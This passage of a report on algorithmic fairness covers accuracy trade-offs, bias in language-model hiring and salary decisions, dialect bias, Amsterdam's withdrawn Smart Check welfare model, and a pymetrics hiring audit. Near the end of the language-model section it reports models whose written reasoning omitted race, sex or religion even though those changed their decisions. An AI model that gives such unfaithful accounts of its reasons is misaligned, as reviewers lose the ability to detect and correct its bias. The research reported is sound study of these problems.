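| Selects everyone qualified | 500 and 500 | 90% | 100% |
| Equal rates, all those selected qualified | 400 and 400 | 90% | 90% |
| Equal rates, extra people in B chosen at random | 400 and 400 | 90% | 83% |

A developer who sees only the labels would report the same 10-point loss in accuracy for each of the three corrected models. Their actual accuracy differs, with one 10 points better than the original, one equally good and one 7 points worse. Chouldechova and Roth observe that the loss in measured accuracy is immediately visible, while recognizing any gain depends on believing that a model should not copy the data.

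The last row also shows that a fairness constraint can make a biased model less accurate. The constraint moves a group's selection rate by whatever amount closes the gap, and it may change the decision for the wrong people. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai therefore go too far when they say that anyone who thinks COMPAS is biased as a measure of reoffending should also accept that a fairness constraint does not make it less accurate for that purpose. Their study did not measure actual offending, so we cannot tell from it which row of the table applies to COMPAS. An institution can find out which row applies to its own model by testing the model on a sample of independent outcomes.

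### Levelling down

A system can become more equal by treating one group worse without helping anyone. An institution that selects 500 people from A and 300 from B could cut A to 300. The selection rates would match, but 200 qualified people would lose their places and nobody in B would gain. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and object that a change that harms some people and benefits no one is hardly an improvement. Moving a place from A to B is different because someone in B gains.

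Sometimes a model can meet equalised odds only by becoming less accurate for one group, which in cancer detection would mean deliberately missing tumours. Suppose a model selects 80 per cent of qualified people in group A and 60 per cent in group B, along with 10 per cent of unqualified people in both. If B's rate cannot be improved at that false positive rate, equalised odds requires A's rate to fall to 60 per cent. The institution could do this by randomly rejecting about 26 per cent of the people the model selected in A and randomly accepting about 3 per cent of those it rejected. If A has 500 qualified people, 100 fewer of them are selected.

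Tying the groups together has some merit. As long as poor results in B hold down its results in A, an institution has an incentive to collect better information on B, as Hardt and colleagues hoped. That may be acceptable for a lender, which bears much of the cost itself, but it is hard to defend in medicine, where patients' health would suffer.

One remedy is to set a minimum for every group instead of requiring equality. For example, the model might have to identify at least 75 per cent of the qualified people in each group. Agarwal and colleagues' method can enforce this because it accepts any limit on a group's true positive rate, including a minimum. Developers can also compare each corrected model with the original, group by group, and reject a correction that makes one group worse off without helping another. More places or a larger budget may allow the disadvantaged group to gain without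 loss to the others.

The mortgage study that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai summarise is an example of levelling up. Constrained training cut the gap in approval rates from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Approvals of Black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, and approvals of other applicants rose from 148,611 to 157,679. But the average loan was 36 per cent smaller, and the false positive rate, measured against the lenders' past decisions, rose by 362 per cent. Those false positives may include good borrowers whom lenders had wrongly refused as well as people who could not repay. Researchers cannot use the past decisions to distinguish the two groups.

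## Reducing inherited bias in language models

Language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, do most of their learning without the separate label that a developer can inspect or replace in a prediction model. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, the model gives a probability to every word that might come next in a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's numbers to make the actual next word more probable. The text itself serves as the label. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" nine times in ten, a well-fitted model gives "she" a probability of about 90 per cent. If a user then sets the model to pick the most likely word every time, "she" will appear 100 per cent of the time, the same kind of jump that a threshold causes in a prediction model.

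Offensive text accounts for only a small part of the bias in training data. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* reviews research on which words tend to occur near each other. In ordinary English, words for women appear near words about family more often than words for men do, and near words about science less often. African-American names appear near negative words more often than European-American names do. Researchers have found many of the same patterns in children's books and television programmes. Most sentences that contribute to these patterns are harmless on their own, so it is not obvious which text to delete.

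Researchers first tried to remove inherited bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent word meanings. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a direction in these numbers that ran from "he" to "she", and removed it from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that much of the bias remained. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and other jobs associated with women, and a simple program could recover most of the old gender associations from these groupings.

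### What later training changes

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is poor at answering questions. Developers train this *base model* further on examples of good answers, and then on people's preferences. In preference training, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model until its answers score well.

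This later training changes behaviour. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured their "own" group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with later training did. Later training can also add new biases, because the people who compare answers have biases of their own. Biderman and colleagues point to evidence that bias from pretraining persists through later training.

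Preference training can also miss discrimination that appears only when someone compares the model's answers to two different requests, because raters normally compare two answers to one request. A rater can mark down an answer that insults a group, but cannot tell from one polite rejection of a job applicant that the model would have accepted the same application under another name.

### Where developers and users can intervene

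| Intervention | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or balancing text | What the model reads in pretraining | Patterns spread across many harmless sentences |
| Preference training | Which answers the model tends to give | Many learned associations, and gaps that no single answer reveals |
| Instructions in the prompt | The request the model responds to | The model itself |
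| Removing names | One cue to a person's group | Other cues, such as colleges, clubs and dialect |
| Editing internal representations | The numbers the model computes as it reads | The trained model, and groups that the edit does not cover |

Filtering can harm the people it is meant to protect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the filters developers use to clean web text remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, the dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. The dialect makes up only 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of the documents in major datasets. The web also contains parodies of it, so a model may learn about its speakers partly from people mocking them. The paper also cites research in which reward models were on average 4 per cent less accurate on texts in the dialect and tended to score them lower, so preference training may add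 to the problem.

Adding instructions to the prompt is the easiest way to reduce bias because anyone who uses a model can do it. Companies sometimes do so without telling the user. Biderman and colleagues describe, for example, how OpenAI added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' image requests, which made the results more varied but did not change the image generator's underlying bias.

### Instructions, hidden names and internal editing

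In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested the last three interventions in the table on hiring decisions. They gave models résumés that differed only in the candidate's apparent race or sex and asked whether to interview the person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. The instructions worked in this simple test, where four open models (ones anyone can download) had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points.

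The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. With the same instructions, the gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three leading commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking them to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting Meta's statements about diversity made little difference, although they had seemed a likely cause.

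Removing names did not solve the problem either. The researchers added one line to anonymous résumés, listing membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Colleges also differ in prestige and region, so race may not explain the whole effect.

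The internal edit worked much better. As a language model reads, it turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists for texts about White people and for texts about Black people, and used the difference to find a direction *u* that represents race. The position of any list *v* along that direction is ⟨*v*, *u*⟩, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. The edit replaces *v* with

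*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*,

which moves every list to the midpoint and changes nothing else about it. If the averages were 4 for White people and 2 for Black people, every list would end up at 3. The researchers made the same edit for sex, and applied both throughout the model.

The remaining gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. The edit also reduced the gap between colleges, although the researchers had found the race direction from texts that did not involve colleges. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

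An employer who uses a commercial model over the internet usually cannot make this edit, because it requires access to the model's internal numbers. The study covered only Black and White candidates, and only men and women. The history of word embeddings also suggests that removing one direction may leave the same information elsewhere. The gaps were small, so whatever remained had little effect on these decisions, but it might have a larger effect on a different task.

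### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Karvonen and Marks found gaps in the opposite direction to the discrimination that researchers have found among human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found the same reversal in a larger test, modelled on a field experiment at 108 large American firms. In that experiment, the firms called back applicants with names common among White Americans 1.6 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with names common among Black Americans.

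Gao and colleagues took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in their names. Each of 14 models saw one candidate at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to a callback. These are the results for the OpenAI and Meta models whose development the researchers traced:

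| Model | Released | White callback rate minus Black callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (could be chance) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (could be chance) |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023 and the only one that favoured White-coded names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-coded names and four had no clear gap. Two of the nine results were weak enough to be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

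The net gap can hide much inconsistency. Swapping the name changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent of them. The model favoured the Black-coded name in about 2,180 of these pairs and the White-coded name in about 1,460, and the 3.01-point gap reflects only the difference between the two. Many candidates of both races therefore lost a callback because of their names.

Gao and colleagues suggest that later training first pushed models past neutrality and then, as the methods improved, brought them back to it. This fits the OpenAI models, but the study did not compare any model before and after that training, and a single model is weak evidence about a generation. Other tests of older models gave different results, so the direction of an older model's bias seems to depend on the test, at least for sex. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), an earlier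 study called JobFair found that GPT-3.5 was biased against men in all three industries it examined.

The researchers also limited the models to one-word answers and switched off reasoning in those that had it. An employer might well ask for a score, a ranking or an explanation instead.

### Why men still got higher salary estimates

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found that language models estimated higher salaries for men than for women. They wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Five models read every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by between 0.98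 and 2.82 per cent.

The most convincing explanation for the different results is that the researchers asked different questions. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked the same group of models, most of them from 2023, about both hiring and pay. Across all the models, women were about 14 per cent more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés, but most of the models offered them less pay.

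This may be because developers look for familiar wrongs, such as rejecting someone for being a woman, whereas a salary estimate looks like a question of fact. Real-world text reflects women's lower earnings, and a model trained on it may correctly predict what an employer would offer a woman. That would be a clear case of historical bias, since an accurate forecast becomes unfair when an employer uses it to set her pay. Neither study tested this explanation.

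Gao and colleagues changed only names, while Keita and colleagues also added a title, pronouns and stereotyped descriptions, such as "empathetic" and "people manager" for a woman or "decisive" and "technical lead" for a man. Their follow-up, with 300 résumés and four models, tested the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male descriptions raised the salary in every case. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models in the ordinary recruiter's role, but in only one in the expert's. Where these had a clear effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

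Some of the gap therefore comes from wording that an employer might consider relevant. The gap can still cause harm, because people who write references tend to describe women and men in these different ways, so the wording acts as a proxy for sex.

The age of the models explains less. Keita and colleagues mostly used older models, including GPT-3.5, which favoured men in both studies. But DeepSeek favoured women by 2.12 points in the callback test and estimated salaries about 2 per cent higher for men, though the two studies may have used different versions. Testing the newest models on salaries would show whether the salary gap has also closed.

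### Dialect and word associations

Names and pronouns are obvious cues, and developers know to test them. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested a subtler cue, dialect. The study gave models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. Many of the texts were pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The study then measured which adjectives, jobs and court verdicts each model predicted for the writer.

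The models linked the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the defendant's text was the only evidence, their verdict was guilty 68.7 per cent of the time for texts in the dialect and 62.1 per cent for texts in standard English. No court decides cases this way, so the figures show that the models were biased against the dialect but don't measure how much harm that would do in practice.

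The researchers also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been through preference training. They scored the adjectives the models associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rose from −0.2 in GPT-3 to 1.0 in GPT-3.5. When the prompt indicated the group only through dialect, the average hardly changed, from −1.1 to −1.0, so preference training had done little to reduce bias against people who wrote in that dialect.

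Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar split in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. GPT-4 did very well on BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model guesses from stereotypes. When a question did not contain enough information, GPT-4 correctly answered that it could not be determined 98 per cent of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have published BBQ results in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

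Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 and seven other models to write one of two group labels next to each word in a list. The researchers calculated the share of words in each half of the list that a model matched to the stereotyped group, added the two shares, and subtracted 1. If "Ben" gets all the office words and "Julia" all the wedding words, the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and an even split gives 0. In one run, GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones. Across the eight models, the researchers found bias on 19 of 21 topics.

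The test has an obvious weakness, since "black" and "white" are also colours with old associations, and the model has to choose one. But the researchers also tested decisions. When they asked GPT-4 to match two candidates to two jobs, it tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive post and the Black candidate for the secretarial one. Such a model could pass a callback test, which only checks who is offered an interview, and still steer Black and White candidates into different jobs.

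Later retests had mixed results. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on 15 of the topics, with and without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 without reasoning to 0.18 with it. OpenAI's fell from 0.41 to 0.13, though that compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. The scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 barely changed. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports an average score of 0.38 on a medical version of the test, with higher scores for large models such as GPT-4o than for a very small one.

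Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, retested three models from 2024 for dialect bias. The models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets, matched in meaning but not dialect, on 12 traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated each tweet separately, the differences between dialects were mostly small to moderate. When they rated both tweets together, as a system that ranks candidates might, the differences grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Naming the dialect often made the differences larger still, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues would have predicted.

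The researchers then trained one model to give both tweets in a pair the same scores. This reduced the difference for about half the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but increased it for eight of the 12 when the model rated them side by side. Training against a bias in one format may therefore do little to reduce it in another.

### Solved, or moved, reversed and hidden

There is a reasonable case that later training has largely solved the problem. Current models rarely produce open stereotypes, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap by race in about 48,000 callback decisions, or by sex in about 96,000. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) also found little or no bias in four models based on names, including Indian surnames associated with particular castes. Many of the remaining callback gaps are similar to or smaller than the 1.6-point gap found among human employers.

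The evidence for hidden bias is stronger, however, because it comes from models that passed the simpler tests. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) let seven models reason before deciding whom to interview, and looked for influences that the models seldom gave as a reason. The decisions favoured women and Black candidates by about 3 to 5 points, so the reversal in the callback test was not simply a result of one-word answers. In a loan test, adding a sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on one application. The model described the same level of debt as a serious obstacle in one version and as acceptable in the other, and did not mention religion in either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which changing the candidate's race or sex had changed a Claude model's decision. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex,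 so a person reviewing such explanations would have no reason to object.

The word tests support the same conclusion. Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that usually appear in bad contexts, such as "cause", which often precedes "damage" or "illness". Unlike social stereotypes, the models' negative associations with these words did not weaken with reasoning. The most likely explanation is that reasoning lets a model recognise and avoid a stereotype without removing the underlying association.

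Later training has greatly reduced open prejudice in language models, and some recent models treat names almost equally in simple decisions. In other models, training has probably reversed the gap between names. Older patterns can still survive where developers have not looked for them, as in salary estimates and responses to dialect. Most of the evidence for this comes from models released before 2026, so newer ones may do better.

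A reversed gap is still a failure under clause 6.1 of the Montreal Declaration. If two applicants have identical qualifications and the model prefers one because of a name, it has created a difference that their records do not justify, whichever group benefits. An institution might decide to favour a disadvantaged group for reasons it can defend in public, but nobody chose the model's preference, and it can change when someone adds a company description to the prompt.

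## Amsterdam's welfare model, from training to withdrawal

Amsterdam built a welfare model under better conditions than most institutions will have, corrected its bias against migrants, and then found a bias in the opposite direction. The model, Smart Check, screened benefit applications and flagged those that staff should investigate. The city began designing it in 2019 and withdrew it in 2023. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), based on a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

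The city had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each new application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and select cases with less bias than its caseworkers did. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.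 According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to prevent debt, since people who receive too much have to repay the excess.

### What the model learned from

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature adds to a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The features did not include sex, nationality or ethnic background, and the city also tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

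The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, so it described people whom staff had already found suspicious. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had judged migrants more harshly, the model could learn the same bias.

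The city presented its plans in late 2021 to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected that features such as year of birth were discriminatory, that the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and that the public had too little control over such algorithms. The developers removed age and some other features but continued the project.

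### The first model's errors

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
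| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The first three rows show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last shows one against Dutch applicants, whose flags were more likely to be wrong. The rows can differ in this way because the two groups had different base rates. The percentages imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in the comparison were investigation-worthy, against 47 per cent of the Dutch. If biased judgments had inflated the 60 per cent figure, some of the flags on non-Dutch applicants that counted as correct were mistakes.

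The city chose the second row as its test of fairness because an unnecessary investigation can be distressing, and officials wanted groups to share that burden equally. They rejected the last row because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

That reasoning is sound but incomplete, and using the false positive rate would have protected individuals better. The city's measure also counts people who did need investigating, which makes the disparity look smaller. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29 per cent worse off, but among applicants who did not need investigating, the model flagged non-Dutch applicants 70 per cent more often than Dutch ones. Equalising the city's measure in this data would still have left a difference of about 30 per cent in the false positive rate.

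The model also wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The city measured its caseworkers' errors in the same way, which few institutions do, and found that they erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

### The correction

The developers reweighted the training data by nationality. Among cases labeled worth investigating, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and they did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link between non-Western nationalities and the label, so the model had less basis for treating features associated with those nationalities as signs of risk.

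When the corrected model was tested on the same past applications, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrong flags, and so did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said of the decision to continue, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

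The reweighted model was fair by one measure and for one characteristic. The gap between men and women, which the developers had not tried to correct, remained. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap, which the city never tested for. The share of flags that were wrong also came to differ more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, because making the model fair by the chosen measure meant flagging Dutch applicants on weaker evidence.

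The impossibility result shows that a model usually cannot meet every fairness criterion at once. It does not show that each improvement must make something else worse, so Lighthouse Reports overstates it by calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed and comparing them to a game of whack-a-mole. The first model flagged non-Dutch applicants too often by three of the four measures, and flagging fewer of them could have improved all three. The result did not require worse outcomes for parents either.

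Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised a different objection, writing that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide discrimination against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular postcodes. The results the city later gave Lighthouse Reports covered sex, age, nationality and parenthood separately, so they could not show whether this was happening.

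### The pilot

The city then piloted the model on real applications. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the city told residents that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. One employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second carried out any investigation, and a third made the final decision. The entry says the pilot ran from April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports puts it between June and August.

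Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model. It wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Both biases were the reverse of the first model's. The city had built the model to reduce investigations, but their number rose, and they were hardly more likely than before to find a case that deserved attention.

The city's research platform gives a more favorable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on performance, and Lighthouse Reports is more specific about what changed. They differ less on bias than they appear to, since de Koning also said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination.

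In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. Two parties asked for another session on how the model worked and what the evaluation had found, and the council accepted the decision the following April.

### What the threshold explains, and what it does not

Investigations probably rose because the model's scores were calibrated to training data in which half the cases were investigation-worthy. If only 7 per cent of live applications are investigation-worthy, and the features are otherwise equally informative, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real chance of about 9 per cent. The city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94 to flag only people with a real chance of at least 56 per cent. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low, because the pilot produced many more false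 positives relative to false negatives.

The unrepresentative training data does not explain why the bias reversed and, if anything, should have had the opposite effect. After a correction that equalised the city's measure on the earlier data, non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating would still have been wrongly flagged about 30 per cent more often than their Dutch counterparts. In live applications, where few people in either group need investigating, that difference would have appeared in the city's measure as a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the pilot found a bias against Dutch ones.

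Reweighting alone cannot explain the result either. The reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often than women on the earlier applications, but it wrongly flagged women more often in the pilot. Unless the difference was due to chance, something other than the reweighting must have changed between the two tests.

The higher rate of wrong flags for women could well be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean 80 men and 98 women, a difference chance could easily produce. If it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, the numbers would be 160 and 195, a difference slightly larger than chance would normally produce. The 22 per cent figure is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying counts.

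The earlier test may have been small too. The smallest group that fits all four published percentages for non-Dutch applicants has 345 people. In a group of that size, the model would have flagged 183 people, 61 of them wrongly. The share of the group wrongly flagged would then have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, as large as the gap the city set out to remove. (The 18-point gap in false positive rates was too large to be due to chance.) Developers who correct a model until a noisy gap disappears can easily correct it too far. That might explain part of the reversal for nationality, but not the reversal for sex, because Amsterdam's developers made no correction for sex.

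The applicants may also have changed. The earlier applications dated from April 2021 to March 2022, more than a year before the pilot. People who applied in 2023 could have had different assets, housing or benefit histories, and the model's errors would then have affected different groups. Running the original and reweighted models on both sets of applications would help to separate the effect of any change in applicants from the effect of reweighting. If the original model was also biased against Dutch applicants in 2023, the new data would be the cause.

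The employees who decided whether each flag was right may also have been biased. The pilot's errors were skewed in the same direction as the caseworkers' errors. If employees more readily agreed that a non-Dutch applicant needed investigating, they would count fewer flags on non-Dutch applicants as wrong, and the model would seem biased against Dutch applicants. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the earlier test weakens it, because investigators also judged the flags in that test and the bias was in the opposite direction.

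The pilot could have narrowed these possibilities if caseworkers had screened the same applications independently. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old process, which left the city with nothing to compare it with. Privacy law also limited the audit by preventing the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. The officials could not reproduce their original division of the data into training and test sets, and some results for the reweighted model differed from the city's own bias report by more than rounding could explain.

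### Whether the city should have tried

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown so much bias. In 2025, Bodaar wondered whether the city had been wrong to start with one of the most complicated systems, and ruled out using AI to assess welfare applicants again. The project had cost the city roughly €500,000 in staff time and other expenses, by its own estimate, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

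De Zwart did not think better methods would have helped, because he thought it wrong to judge people by data on how others had behaved. In November 2023 he advised the city that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that there was not enough evidence that it was needed. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, objected that officials had spent years on protocols before politicians had discussed what kinds of profiling they would accept.

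The Participation Council had called the algorithm disproportionate before there were any results, putting the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 per cent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said that the risk of discrimination was one reason the council had opposed the pilot. She was not surprised to hear that caseworkers were biased either, since the council had always said so.

That last point troubles some of the project's defenders. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, observed that stopping was also a decision to return to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The Montreal Declaration has the same asymmetry, because clause 6.1 applies only to AI systems.

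The pilot was a partial success as a test. It revealed a problem after about 1,600 applications, and the city acted on it. But the pilot was too poorly designed to show what had gone wrong, so it provides little evidence that reweighting was to blame or that another year would have fixed the model. The council's objection applies even to a fairer model, which would still have examined every applicant's data to find a small number of errors. Whether that is proportionate is a political question.

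Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* credits Amsterdam with following all the advice in the responsible AI playbook. That is generous, because the city trained the model only on people already under suspicion, and in the earlier test investigators re-examined only the applications that the model had flagged. In Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 draft letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not entirely prevent bias in the human process, because everyone has it, but planned to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias played a part.

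## Auditing a hiring system in use

A hiring system that employers use for years produces far more evidence than Amsterdam's pilot did. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for other firms. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

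Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job, chosen by the employer, from those of random profiles in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average it rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants, most of whom employers probably never looked at.

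The label therefore means "plays like our current staff". Using it can reproduce past hiring patterns even though the models, unlike language models that screen résumés, are not given names. Suppose 40 of the 50 employees come from group A, where 60 per cent of people play cautiously, and 10 come from group B, where 30 per cent do. Then 54 per cent of the employees play cautiously, compared with 45 per cent of a database split evenly between the groups. The model will treat caution as a sign of suitability and favour group A, even if caution has nothing to do with the job.

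Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether this happened. They could not see how pymetrics had developed its models, and they had no measure of which applicants would have done the job well. A model trained on as few as 50 employees could also treat groups differently by accident.

### Equal in total, unequal by position

The company tried to remove bias from each model before use. Outside researchers funded by the company inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against unequal selection rates. Overall, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

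But people apply for particular jobs, and American guidelines call for assessing each job separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.62 per cent) had a ratio below 0.8 and a gap that chance was unlikely to explain. These positions received 25.87 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions failed the same test, and these received 14.74 per cent of their applications. If Black and Asian applicants to the failing positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone through.

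An invented example with two jobs shows how a total can hide this:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 90 of 100 (90%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Analyst | 180 of 400 (45%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.67 |
| Total | 270 of 500 (54%) | 270 of 500 (54%) | 1.00 |

Members of group B are selected at a lower rate for both jobs, but most of them applied for the job that was easier to get, which raises their overall rate. Disparities in opposite directions can also cancel out, as they would if a system recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses.

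### Separating real gaps from chance

Because a low ratio in a single position may be luck, Bommasani and colleagues also required the gap to be statistically significant. Their test divides the gap by the amount of variation that chance would normally produce:

*z* = (*s*ᴬ − *s*ᴮ) ÷ √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*ᴬ + 1/*n*ᴮ)].

Here *s*ᴬ and *s*ᴮ are the two selection rates, *s* is the rate for both groups together, and *n*ᴬ and *n*ᴮ are the numbers of applicants. A gap counts as significant if *z* is at least 1.96, because chance alone produces a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in 20. If an employer selects five of ten people from A and three of ten from B, *z* is only 0.9. If it selects 500 of 1,000 and 300 of 1,000, the impact ratio is still 0.6, but *z* is 9.1. In the two-job example, *z* is 5.7 for customer service and 2.7 for analysts.

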